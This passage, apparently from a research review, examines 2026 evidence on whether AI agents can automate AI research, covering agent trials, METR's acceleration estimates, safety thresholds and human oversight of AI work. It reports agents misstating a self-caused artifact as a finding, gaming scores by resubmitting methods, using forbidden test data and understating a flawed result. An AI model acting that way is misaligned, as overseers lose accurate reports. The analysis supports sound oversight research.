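- They didn't backtrack from dead ends. The agent working on data drift had rejected all six of its approaches within 14 hours, and it never changed direction again although it had more than 100 hours left.
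- They managed their resources badly. Both used less than half of their model budget, and one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline.
- They drifted away from their instructions. The personas agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five, and both papers broke the page limit.

The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faulty computing environments and wrote code to reproduce their results. In a survey before the experiment, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The only such error was the fault in OpenClaw itself.

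Over many rounds of revision, the AI reviewer built into the set-up never recommended accepting the agents' work, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts raised later. But it listed serious flaws next to trivial ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. David Africa, one of the graders, noted in a progress report that Kirgis and colleagues quote that each new hypothesis was more limited and duller than the one the agent had just dropped.

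A repeat of the data-drift project with GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own scaffold, produced most of the same failures. GPT-5.6 Sol made the opposite mistake with its budget, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days. It found a real dataset, whereas Opus 4.8 had relied mainly on artificial changes to the data. A simple software fault is an unlikely explanation because most of these failures occurred with both models and scaffolds, but the evidence covers only two research questions.

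The grading is also a weakness, because the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They published the reviews and logs, except for material on the paper that is still private, so that others can check their interpretation.

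A bigger gap is that no person worked on these questions for six days with $3,000, and nobody graded a human paper in the same way. The agents were judged by the standard of a top conference, which most researchers would also fail to meet in six days. NeurIPS's own tests of its reviewing found that a second committee would have rejected about half of its accepted papers, so even good papers often fail. Still, a score of 1 or 2 is well below borderline, and the objections were to basic reasoning.

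The five failures suggest that a person could improve such a project with little effort, for example by telling the agent on the second day that its data are too artificial. At $150 an hour, an hour of an author's time each day would add $900 to the cost, less than a third of the model budget. Nobody has run a human-AI arm like this, with rules for how the person steers the agent.

### Newer models on Epoch AI's own work

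Models have improved since Opus 4.8, but tests on real work still show similar weaknesses. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports results for those two models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI, an institute that studies AI. None of the six met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

*The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes an October round of the test as 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models at the time, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over.

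A model can meet a high share of a task's criteria on average and still rarely meet all of them in one attempt. Suppose a task has 20 criteria and a model meets each one 90% of the time, independently of the others. It will meet all 20 in about 12% of its attempts (0.9²⁰). To pass half the time, it would have to meet each criterion about 97% of the time. Scores on a test that counts only complete successes can therefore stay near zero for several generations of models and then rise quickly.

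Hong and colleagues also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. The result that "none met the standard" therefore applies to the remaining tasks, not to everything Epoch AI's staff do.

One failure in October closely resembles those in the shadow evaluations. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported this as a key finding about those models' abilities, although its own set-up had caused the problem. In general, the models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement.

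Epoch AI mostly studies AI systems rather than building them, so graphics and articles about AI are only marginal examples of AI research as defined here. InnovationEval, a separate test from the same institute, is more directly relevant. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) concludes from the test's early evidence that it cannot yet do so.

### Claude agents against alignment researchers

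Anthropic has reported the opposite result twice in 2026, both times on research into making AI systems behave as intended. In the first experiment, agents had to train a strong model using only supervision from a weaker one, a small-scale version of people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. They were measured on the "performance gap recovered", where, according to The Decoder, 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 means the strong model reaches its full ability.

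Two of Anthropic's researchers spent seven days improving four promising methods from earlier work and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked for five days, or 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97. Anthropic puts the agents' cost at about $18,000, including the training runs. If the two researchers worked eight hours a day at $150 an hour, their 112 hours of labour cost $16,800, so the spending was similar even though the agents worked far more hours.

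Wen, Qiu and colleagues conclude in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that automating this kind of research is already practical. However, the human arm had only two people, and the work was not randomly assigned. The method scored 0.97 on two small models, but according to The Decoder's headline, the gains disappeared in production.

The August experiment, reported in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), involved more people and covered more problems. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train small models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and giving in to jailbreaks. For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one processor, saw the score and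 tried again.

A method's overall score was the geometric mean of its results on three to five safety benchmarks. Each result was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved, (benchmark score − baseline)/(1 − baseline). A poor result on one benchmark lowers a geometric mean more than an ordinary average. For example, shares of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.57 but a geometric mean of 0.40. Methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities didn't count.

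The best methods achieved between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking, or exploiting a flawed measure of success) of the possible improvement. For all ten behaviours, they also beat the untrained models on benchmarks the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 runs and excluded the 2.4% in which they detected cheating, such as resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance.

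For the human baseline, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the behaviours. They could use AI to search for papers and write up the idea, but the concept had to be their own. Their ideas did worse than the agents' best methods, which on average overtook the best human ideas after six hours.

The people couldn't see a score and try again, though, while the agents tried about 160 methods for a typical behaviour. If people and agents had equally good ideas, with scores that followed a bell curve, the best of 160 ideas would be about 2.7 standard deviations above average, and the best of four (roughly the number of human ideas per behaviour) would be about 1.0 above. The agents would win easily without having better ideas. For this reason, Chen and colleagues treat the result more as support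 for a division of labour than as a direct comparison. In that division, people choose the benchmarks, agents search for methods and people refine the best ones.

The agents were still cheaper. Model use cost about $4 an hour per agent, so running five agents for 48 hours each cost $960, excluding processor time. One researcher's eight hours cost $1,200.

Chen and colleagues also started some agents from a human idea. The agents had to implement it faithfully and try to improve it, but could abandon it if another approach was clearly better. This is a human-AI arm with very narrow rules, since the person supplies one idea and then leaves. These runs did no better than runs in which the agents chose their own direction, so the human contribution was about zero. The agents in both groups had read the same survey of published research, so they already had many human ideas to start from.

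### One model, two opposite results

These results look hard to reconcile until they are set next to what each study measured.

| Study | Main models | Judged by | AI working alone | People working with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brodeur and colleagues | 2024 or earlier | Reproductions and errors found | 37%, with some guidance, against about 94% for people | As good as people at reproducing, worse at finding errors |
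| Nadgir and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | Time to a result | 97% on an easier benchmark | About twice as fast as people |
| Si and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Blind expert review | More novel ideas, but the lead vanished after execution | Human selection added little |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol | The original authors, for Opus 4.8 | Two rejections | Not tested |
| Hong | Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra | Employee standard | No model met it | Not tested |
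| Chen and colleagues | Opus 4.8 | Safety benchmarks | Better than one-shot human ideas | Human starting ideas added nothing |

Across the 2026 studies, agents could do most of the engineering. They ran other people's code, repaired broken environments and managed long series of experiments, usually without help. Where experts judged the work as a whole, they found that it fell short because the agents chose weak data, trusted faulty experiments or carried on with a poor plan. Few of their criticisms concerned programming.

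The results on reproduction disagree partly because the studies tested models from different dates, but that can't explain the sharpest conflict in the table, which involves a single model. Opus 4.8's ideas outperformed researchers' ideas in Anthropic's August experiment, yet in the shadow evaluations it wrote two papers that were clearly rejected.

The difference in tasks is the most likely reason. Anthropic's agents got a score after every half-hour of training, so they could use the scores to discard bad ideas instead of having to judge the ideas themselves. In the shadow evaluations, an agent had to decide for itself whether a failed experiment had disproved the hypothesis or had merely been too small, and the projects went wrong at this step. The human work used for comparison also differed. Anthropic compared days of automated search with up to eight hours of human thinking without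 feedback, while the shadow evaluations held six days of agent work to a standard that people usually take months to reach.

Differences in how the work was judged may also explain some of the conflict. A method that combines known tricks gets full credit on a benchmark, but a conference reviewer may reject it as unoriginal. Experts rated the AI's ideas lower after execution, which shows that their opinions can change a lot once they see results. Expert reviews of proposals and of finished projects therefore shouldn't count as the same measure.

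The results on the human contribution conflict less than the last column suggests, because people's roles differed so much between studies. People added little by picking from a list of AI ideas or by supplying a starting idea. In both cases they could not intervene while the agent was working, which is when the agents in the shadow evaluations most needed intervention. Nadgir and colleagues allowed people to intervene, but on tasks where the agent rarely needed it.

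Two further experiments with Opus 4.8 could separate the effect of the task from that of the judging. One would repeat the data-drift project with an automatic score, since a program can check how often a detector is right. If the agent then found a good detector, the lack of feedback would explain much of its earlier failure. In the other, alignment experts would review write-ups of the winning methods from Anthropic's experiment mixed with human papers, all anonymised. If the experts rejected the agents' papers and accepted most of the human ones, Anthropic's benchmarks must have measured something other than what experts look for in research.

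## What the results say about automating AI research

Claude Opus 4.8 found better training methods than alignment researchers did, but it wrote two papers that experts rejected. A win for the AI-only arm is therefore not enough to show that AI systems could do AI research without people. That conclusion needs four more premises, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

### From "the AI did best" to "AI can do the research"

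If the AI-only arm outscores both people and teams, AI systems could take over AI research provided that:

1. the tasks represent the work
2. the scores capture what matters about the work
3. the cost is acceptable
4. AI systems can join separate tasks into projects without people.

No existing test establishes the first premise. If tests cover 40% of research hours, an AI that wins on 90% of the tested work could be winning on anywhere from 36% to 96% of all research hours. Experts can therefore accept the same scores and still disagree. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Toner, Beers and colleagues on an expert workshop, describes some observers who take AI's growing role in the companies' research as a sign that full automation is coming, and others who see it as an ordinary extension of existing software. Wins at choosing research directions or coordinating projects would support the premise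 far better than more wins at coding.

The second premise needs to be weakened at least. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed automatic tests, and only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up in the NanoGPT contest came from changes the contest's maintainer would accept. An AI could still be ahead after unacceptable work was excluded, if its lead was large or if human work lost as much under the same inspection. The best support for the premise would be experts ranking the arms in the same order as the automatic scores, without knowing which arm produced which work. For new training methods, organisers could also check whether the winning method still works on a much larger model.

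Whether the cost is acceptable depends on the problem. In Anthropic's alignment experiment, five agents used $960 of model time per behaviour, less than one researcher's daily wages. In the NanoGPT contest, $10,000 bought an improvement that people would have produced for about $3,750. Processors may be a tighter limit than money, because a laboratory that runs ten times as many experiments on the same machines has to make each one smaller. Chan and colleagues suggest that limited computing power and the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work could limit acceleration. A convincing cost figure would include failed runs, processor time and checking, and divide the total by the number of results that experts accept.

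Most trials give each participant a ready-made problem and collect one answer, so they hardly test the fourth premise. In a project, each step builds on the one before. An agent that gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time will finish only 35% of projects with every step correct. If it notices four in five of its errors and gets one more try at those steps, this rises to 75%. The success rate therefore depends heavily on whether agents notice their own mistakes, and in the shadow evaluations they often didn't. To support the premise, a trial would need AI systems to carry whole projects from question to result without human help, and experts to grade those projects blind alongside human projects given the same time and money.

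If one of the premises is false, the argument fails, but AI may still change research a great deal. A laboratory might prefer an agent that does slightly worse work at a twentieth of the price. Research can also speed up long before it is fully automated. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking this possibility when arguing that the risk from automated research was very low.

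### From "the team did best" to "people are still needed"

The opposite argument starts from results that improve when a person is involved. It holds only if the gain comes from the person rather than from extra computing or a second attempt, is worth the money, and lasts.

A sceptic can object that the human contribution is small. In Nadgir and colleagues' trial, people did nothing beyond starting the agent in 19 of 25 sessions. Somebody still had to be available for the other six, because nobody knew beforehand which sessions would need help, but being available doesn't take up all of a person's time. If each of the six had taken ten minutes of a person's attention, one hour would have covered all 25 sessions. People may still be needed, but only a few of them for a great many agents.

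The human contribution may also cost too much. For example, an agent might score 0.60 for $200, while a team that includes an engineer for a day scores 0.66 for $1,400. The same $1,400 would pay for seven runs of the agent. The best of those runs might well score above 0.66, but if the agent can't tell which run that is, the laboratory still needs the engineer's judgement. Only a comparison at equal total cost can settle this, and nobody has yet made one on AI research.

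Even if people's contribution is large and cheap, it may not last long. In chess, the human contribution took many years to disappear, but new AI models now arrive every few months. If the contribution halved with each generation of models, it would shrink from 0.16 to 0.02 after three generations, perhaps before a trial of the first generation was published. A laboratory deciding whether to hire and train researchers needs to know the trend more than the latest value. The case for including people would be much stronger if their contribution stayed positive through several generations, on tasks that got harder as the models improved.

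The sceptic's first objection also has a weakness. People may do a small part of the work and still hold up all of it.

### How the remaining work limits the speed-up

The effect of such a bottleneck follows from a formula that computer scientists know as Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the original working time that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that share becomes. If p = 0.7 and s = 10, AI cuts 70 hours of a 100-hour project to 7 and leaves the other 30 unchanged. The project then takes 37 hours, a speed-up of 2.7. If p = 0.4 and s is still 10, it takes 60 + 4 = 64 hours, a speed-up of 1.56.

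Faster AI doesn't help much in the second case. Raising s from 10 to 20 increases the speed-up from 1.56 to 1.61, and even an AI that needed no time would increase it only to 1.67. AI can't double the pace of the work unless it speeds up more than half of it. This makes task coverage more important than the exact size of s. If s is 10, the range of 36% to 96% from the trial with 40% coverage gives a speed-up of 1.5 to 7.4.

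The formula assumes that every project needs as much coding, deciding and writing as before. But researchers do more of the tasks that AI makes easier. An engineer who can run ten experiments with the effort that one used to take may try all ten ideas instead of spending a day choosing between them. In an earlier staff survey at Anthropic, 27% of the work done with Claude consisted of tasks that nobody would otherwise have done, such as building interactive dashboards. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objects to measures such as the fraction of work done by AI because having AI changes what work a company does.

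Economists often describe such shifts with a Cobb-Douglas function. It multiplies the two kinds of work, each raised to a power that reflects its importance:

research output = (work AI speeds up)^p × (other work)^(1 − p)

Researchers in this model keep dividing their hours between the two kinds of work in the same proportions, so they do s times as much of the first kind and the same amount of the second. Output rises by a factor of s^p.

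| Share p | Factor s | Speed-up with a fixed mix | Speed-up with a shifting mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 10 | 1.56 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 2.7 | 5.0 |
| 0.4 | 100 | 1.66 | 6.3 |
| 0.7 | 100 | 3.3 | 25 |

The two columns differ only because they make different assumptions about how well plentiful work can replace scarce work. It can't replace any if the mix of work is fixed, but if the mix can shift, it can always replace some, with diminishing returns.

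Anthropic's code output suggests that its mix of coding and other research work has shifted. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If the mix were fixed, eight times the code would mean eight times the research, which hardly anybody believes. Kwa (2026), of METR, argues that standard economic models imply more than a twofold uplift from coding agents alone, if today's lines of code are as good as the old ones and no wordier. The Cobb-Douglas function gives about that figure if coding has a weight of one third, since 8^(1/3) = 2. If half of today's lines are padding, the uplift drops to 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

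Trials with fixed tasks can't settle the question of automating AI research, because participants can't change what they work on. Settling it would require trials in which people use AI in their own jobs for months.

### More projects but no more papers

Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports a two-arm uplift trial on social scientists' ongoing research. The company looked for people who weren't yet using coding agents and chose 400 of them at random to receive its own agent, Claude Code, free for two months. Six months after the start, those given Claude Code had begun 14% more empirical projects than the control group but had not submitted or posted more papers. Faisal's *Anthropic Gave 400 Scientists Claude Code* (2026) adds that their work scored no better on quality.

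A bottleneck would explain this pattern. An agent speeds up data cleaning and analysis, but *클로드 코드 받은 연구자, 프로젝트는 14% 늘었지만 논문 성과는 뚜렷한 차이 없었다* (송, 2026) reports that obtaining data and writing still held researchers back. People would then start more projects but finish them at the same rate as before.

Six months may be too short for extra projects to become papers, though. A social scientist who starts a project in May will rarely have a paper by September. The two groups also differed only modestly in their use of AI. In the group with free access, 42% used AI for analysis, against 35% of the control group. For data cleaning the figures were 34% and 25%, and for checking whether results were robust, 39% and 28%. A difference of 7 to 11 percentage points in use is unlikely to produce a large difference in output. Following the same people for another two years would help to show whether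 the extra projects were only slow to become papers or whether the bottleneck stopped them.

Random assignment changed the conclusion about working papers. Before the experiment, Anthropic surveyed 1,260 social scientists for *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026). Those who already used coding agents had started about 10% more empirical projects than colleagues in the same field and career stage, close to the 14% increase in the trial. They had also posted about 75% more working papers, but the trial found no such effect. As Anthropic warned at the time, the early users may already have been more productive. They had also chosen to use the agents and had more practice with them, so selection may not explain the whole 75%.

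AI laboratories have different bottlenecks. Their researchers rarely wait for survey data or journal editors, and a new training method can be useful even if nobody writes it up. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) describes Anthropic's analysis of more than 207,000 scientific sessions with Claude, which estimated that current technology gives about a twofold gain in computational fields, while laboratory work limits the gain in biology and chemistry. AI research is mostly computational, but some training runs occupy thousands of processors for weeks, and, as with laboratory work, researchers can't shorten them by thinking faster.

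### How much faster Anthropic is improving its models

The most detailed evidence from AI research in practice is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

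METR's central estimate is that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The public part of the evidence is an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale and produced the 1.9-fold rate (interval 1.5 to 2.8) mentioned earlier.

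Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The 1.9 estimate would be inflated only in the first case.

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the rate of progress has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. According to Lorica, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. The attribution to AI is the part that bears on automation, but it is also the hardest for outsiders to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. METR says the company wanted to remove "confidential information that could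 accelerate other AI developers". Much of the removed evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems), Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the scores of public models alone would fit a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. Mowshowitz thinks the scores of unreleased models rule out that explanation. METR also found no clear bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but the redactions cover that analysis too.

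METR's assessment covers every stage of research, with real deadlines and the actual limits on processors, but it compares one company with its own past, and many things besides AI changed between the two periods. A randomised trial can isolate AI's effect, but only on the tasks it includes. Each method can be used to check the other. For example, if AI has doubled the pace of progress at a company, a trial with that company's staff, tools and typical work should find a very large uplift.

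### How large the uplift would have to be

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra estimates the size of this acceleration. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment and has not seen its redacted parts.

The calculation starts from the two sources of AI progress, more computing for training and better algorithms. If the growth in computing hasn't sped up, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast for the overall rate of progress to double. If each source contributed half of the earlier progress, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast (1 + 3 = 4, twice the original 1 + 1). If algorithms contributed two thirds, 2.5 times as fast would be enough. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

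Better algorithms require both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. If the two are equally important in a Cobb-Douglas function, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, so making it 2 to 3 times faster requires a labour speed-up of about 4 to 9 times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra guesses that the present figure is around 10.

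The estimate depends heavily on the squaring. If labour had a weight of two thirds instead of one half, the range would be about 2.8 to 5.2. Cotra notes that staff at Anthropic informally report an uplift of about 12, which fits the estimate. But the developers in METR's 2025 trial were wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down, so staff impressions add little support.

Cotra's "speed-up in labour" is what Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls serial labour acceleration. The standard is demanding because a fourfold acceleration means AI is as useful to the company as having every technical employee do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. According to the post, Anthropic had probably not reached this level with Mythos.

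None of the trials found an effect nearly that large. METR's fixed-task pilot found a factor of 1.8 between two models on one script, and Nadgir and colleagues' evaluators worked about twice as fast with an agent. In the May survey by METR (2026), technical workers reported a median speed-up of 3 but estimated that the value of their work rose by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. These figures don't refute Cotra, because Anthropic's researchers have newer models, far more computing for agents, and work that lets them run many agents at once. Still, the factor of 2 in trials is far below the 4 to 10 that Cotra calculated. Either the trials miss most of the benefit, or something besides AI explains more of Anthropic's acceleration than METR thinks.

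Anthropic estimated in September that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research in August. If the mix of work stayed the same and the work Claude led took no human time, that alone would speed up research labour by a factor of 1/0.74, or about 1.35. To reach even a factor of 4, researchers would also have to do the remaining 74% about three times as fast. That is possible, because Claude helps with much of the work it doesn't lead. But the work Claude led can't be the main source of so large a speed-up unless the mix of work has changed a lot.

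Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend in Anthropic's figures. If it continued, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. The share rose from under 1% in only six months, so the projection is based on a short history. Extending the trend also assumes that the remaining tasks are no harder to automate than those already automated, and the results on choosing ideas and judging evidence give some reason to doubt that.

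### What trials could add to safety thresholds

These estimates are useful in practice for safety frameworks, the documents in which AI companies commit to stronger safeguards once their models reach certain abilities. Cotra summarises the version of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect since July 2026 as setting two conditions for its AI research threshold. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and the cause must plausibly be AI's automation of that research rather than growth in computing or other inputs.

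People with access to much the same evidence have disagreed about whether Anthropic has met them. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that Anthropic publicly reported in August that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. In the unpublished version that METR read, the central estimate was only slightly under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also said the true factor could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

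In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic was telling investors in its stock market listing filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, though Cotra thinks it already had.

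One problem with the policy, as Cotra describes it, is that it sets a threshold without saying how sure a company must be that the threshold has been passed. If we interpret METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 probabilistically, the chance that the rate has more than doubled is roughly 40%. Whether a company would act on that depends on whether it requires certainty or only a substantial chance. The multiple also depends on the baseline, and is lower when measured against the fastest sustained rate in the past than against the average rate.

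Trials can't measure the first condition, because they don't observe a company's overall progress, but they could help with the second. An organiser would randomly assign a company's own research tasks to people with and without AI, then use assumptions like Cotra's to convert the uplift into a rate of progress. If labour and computing for experiments are equally important, and algorithms supplied half of earlier growth, the conversion works out as follows.

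| Uplift in research labour | Progress on algorithms | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.2 times the old rate | 1.1 times the old rate |
| 4 | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 | 3 times | 2 times |

AI would be an unlikely cause of a doubling if its uplift on representative tasks were 1.5, and a very plausible cause if the uplift were 9. Any doubts about the assumptions also apply to the table, so a company should choose the assumptions before it sees the results.

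Trials could also give earlier warning than measurements of the rate of progress, since a doubled rate can be measured only after it has lasted for months. Chan and colleagues class their three-arm trial among the leading indicators, which show what AI could do before a company's work has changed. A framework might, for example, require new safeguards if the AI-only arm matches the human-AI arm at equal cost, in two successive trials, on tasks that represent most research hours.

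Companies now often rely on staff surveys for such judgements. METR's May review found that the survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was small and the framing and answer options were poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. A preregistered trial would fix most of these faults, but the engineers qualified to take part are the ones the company is least willing to spare, and the tasks are confidential. A workable compromise might be a small fixed-task trial for each major model, run inside the company by outside evaluators who choose the tasks.

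## What the results say about the need for oversight

A higher score for engineers working with an agent than for the agent alone is evidence of a need for oversight only if the engineers' role was to check and correct the agent's work. If the rules also let them steer the agent or work in parallel with it, they may have raised the score even though its work needed no correction.

*DiscoveryAgent* (2026), a paper on an AI research system, reports a gain from human steering. The system built models to predict how mutations change a protein's function, once alone and once with guidance from a machine-learning scientist, who pointed it towards learning the effects directly from the measurements. Across 217 sets of measurements, the median correlation between predictions and measurements was 0.551 with guidance and 0.531 without. The guided project did better because it took a better approach,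 so its lead isn't evidence that the unguided work contained errors.

### Separate arms for reviewing and steering

Records of ordinary work often mix directing an AI system with checking its work. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, compared reviews of AI-written and human-written code changes on GitHub. Most AI-written changes got no review, and the people who did get involved were often directing the agent instead of evaluating its work separately. Counting their comments as reviews would overstate the amount of checking.

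A trial can separate the roles with four arms, in which people only review, only steer, do both or do neither. The last of these is the ordinary AI-only arm. Here are some invented scores:

| | No steering | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Review | 0.66 | 0.70 |

An ordinary trial would compare 0.70 with human help to 0.60 without it and report a human contribution of 0.10. Comparing all four arms shows that review adds 0.06 when the agent is unsteered but only 0.02 when an engineer steers it, perhaps because steering has already prevented some of the errors. A laboratory that lets its agents run unattended therefore has more to gain from review than one whose engineers direct them closely.

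Steering can include some oversight, as when an engineer redirects an agent because it has misread the data rather than to suggest a cleverer method. Organisers should therefore record the reason for each intervention. If a script gets both steering and review, different people should do the two jobs so that nobody judges their own idea.

With four separate arms, if scores have a standard deviation of 0.20, a trial needs about 800 attempts per arm to show that review helps unsteered agents by 0.04 more than steered ones. Organisers can use far fewer runs if they score every finished script twice, before and after review. They then need only two groups, steered and unsteered, because each script serves as its own comparison. If the change in score from review has a standard deviation of 0.10, about 100 runs per group are enough.

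The scoring must also allow for reviewers who lower a score by catching invalid results. In an earlier round of the protein project, an AI auditing tool found that the system had downloaded test data it was supposed to avoid. Throwing out such a result lowers the average score, so organisers should correct inflated scores before they compare the arms. Otherwise, good reviewers will appear to do harm.

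### What reviewers miss

Even under review-only rules, the improvement in the score measures only the errors people repaired, which may be far fewer than the work contained. If 20 of 100 AI-written scripts are seriously flawed, reviewers who repair 15 of them raise the success rate from 80% to 95%, while hurried reviewers who repair two raise it only to 82%. A reader could mistake the smaller gain for a sign that the agent hardly needs oversight.

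Organisers can measure how much reviewers miss by planting errors in the work. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), reviewers in controlled trials of scientific peer review found only a quarter to a third of the planted errors, and training helped little.

*DiscoveryAgent* reports a small test in which eight reviewers had an hour to find errors inserted into an AI-written paper. Four reviewers had only the paper and its code, and together they found one error, an average of 0.25 each. The other four could also question an AI auditing tool with access to the project's records, and they found an average of 3.5 each. Eight people are too few for a reliable estimate of the tool's benefit, and the developers were testing their own system. Still, access to the code was clearly not enough for the first group.

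Access to the records seems to help AI reviewers a great deal too. In another test, AI auditors had to pick out 25 false claims from a list of 50. Their F1 score, which is 1 if an auditor flags every false claim and no true ones, was 0.965 when they could search the system's records and 0.268 when they had only the report. This tests only whether a report matches the records, and a report that matches them can still draw the wrong conclusion from a bad experiment.

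Adding more AI reviewers may help less than expected, because similar models make similar mistakes. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a panel of nine AI judges that was equivalent to only about two independent votes. If each reviewer catches 30% of errors, nine independent reviewers would catch 96% (1 − 0.7⁹), but two would catch only 51%.

### Human decision points in AI-run social science

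The most direct experiment on oversight of AI research used projects in social science rather than AI. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) had a system of AI agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6 carry out 280 projects, from the research question to a draft paper.

In the constrained version, fixed computer code prepared the data and ran the statistics, and the AI did only the reasoning. A person had to approve the research question, the method for establishing cause and effect, and publication. In the unconstrained version, the same model wrote its own analysis code and moved from stage to stage without approval. Each version ran 25 times on each of four datasets. Three experts who didn't know which version they were judging found critical failures in 72% of the unconstrained runs and 16% of the constrained ones.

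That comparison changes both the analysis code and the human decisions. To separate their effects, Zhu and colleagues ran another 80 projects on two of the datasets.

| Analysis code | Human decisions | Runs | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Yes | 20 | 20% |
| Fixed | No | 20 | 35% |
| Written by the AI | Yes | 20 | 45% |
| Written by the AI | No | 20 | 70% |

Human decisions lowered the failure rate by 20 percentage points, averaged over both kinds of code (95% confidence interval roughly −1 to 41). Fixed code lowered it by 30 points (9 to 51). The evidence is therefore stronger for fixed code than for human oversight, although the paper credits oversight in its subtitle. Human decisions appeared to help more when the AI wrote its own code (25 points, against 15 with fixed code), but with 20 runs per condition this difference could easily be chance.

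Some of the decisions were checks, such as approving a method or a finished paper, but choosing the research question was closer to steering. In one example of checking, the person at the last decision point refused to approve a paper. The AI system had tried to estimate how a Chinese health insurance scheme affected inflammation by comparing rural people with urban ones. A standard test showed that the two groups had already been diverging before the scheme began, and the system understated this in early drafts.

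Zhu and colleagues count such a refusal as a success because no unreliable claim got out. That is reasonable for measuring safety, but it makes the constrained version look more productive than it was. The experts judged the method not credible in 35 of the 100 constrained runs, but only 16 runs counted as failures. So at least 19 runs had a weak method without counting as failures, presumably because somebody withheld the results. At most 65 runs can have produced a sound paper, compared with 28 in the unconstrained version. This is still a large improvement, but smaller than the fall in failures from 72% to 16% suggests.

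Whether oversight on this scale is affordable depends mostly on how long the human decisions take, which nobody measured. AI use cost about $0.80 to $1.50 per run. If each of the three decisions took ten minutes at $150 an hour, people's time would cost $75 per run, at least 50 times as much.

### Why a more reliable AI can need more oversight

Better results from AI working alone don't necessarily reduce the need for oversight, because a laboratory with a better AI will probably use it to produce more. Suppose people make 100 code changes a month and 5 are seriously flawed. If an AI makes 1,000 changes a month and only 2% are seriously flawed, there are 20 flawed changes and ten times as many changes to review. The table assumes that a review takes half an hour and catches 60% of flaws.

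| | People | AI, every change reviewed | AI, same review hours as before |
|---|---|---|---|
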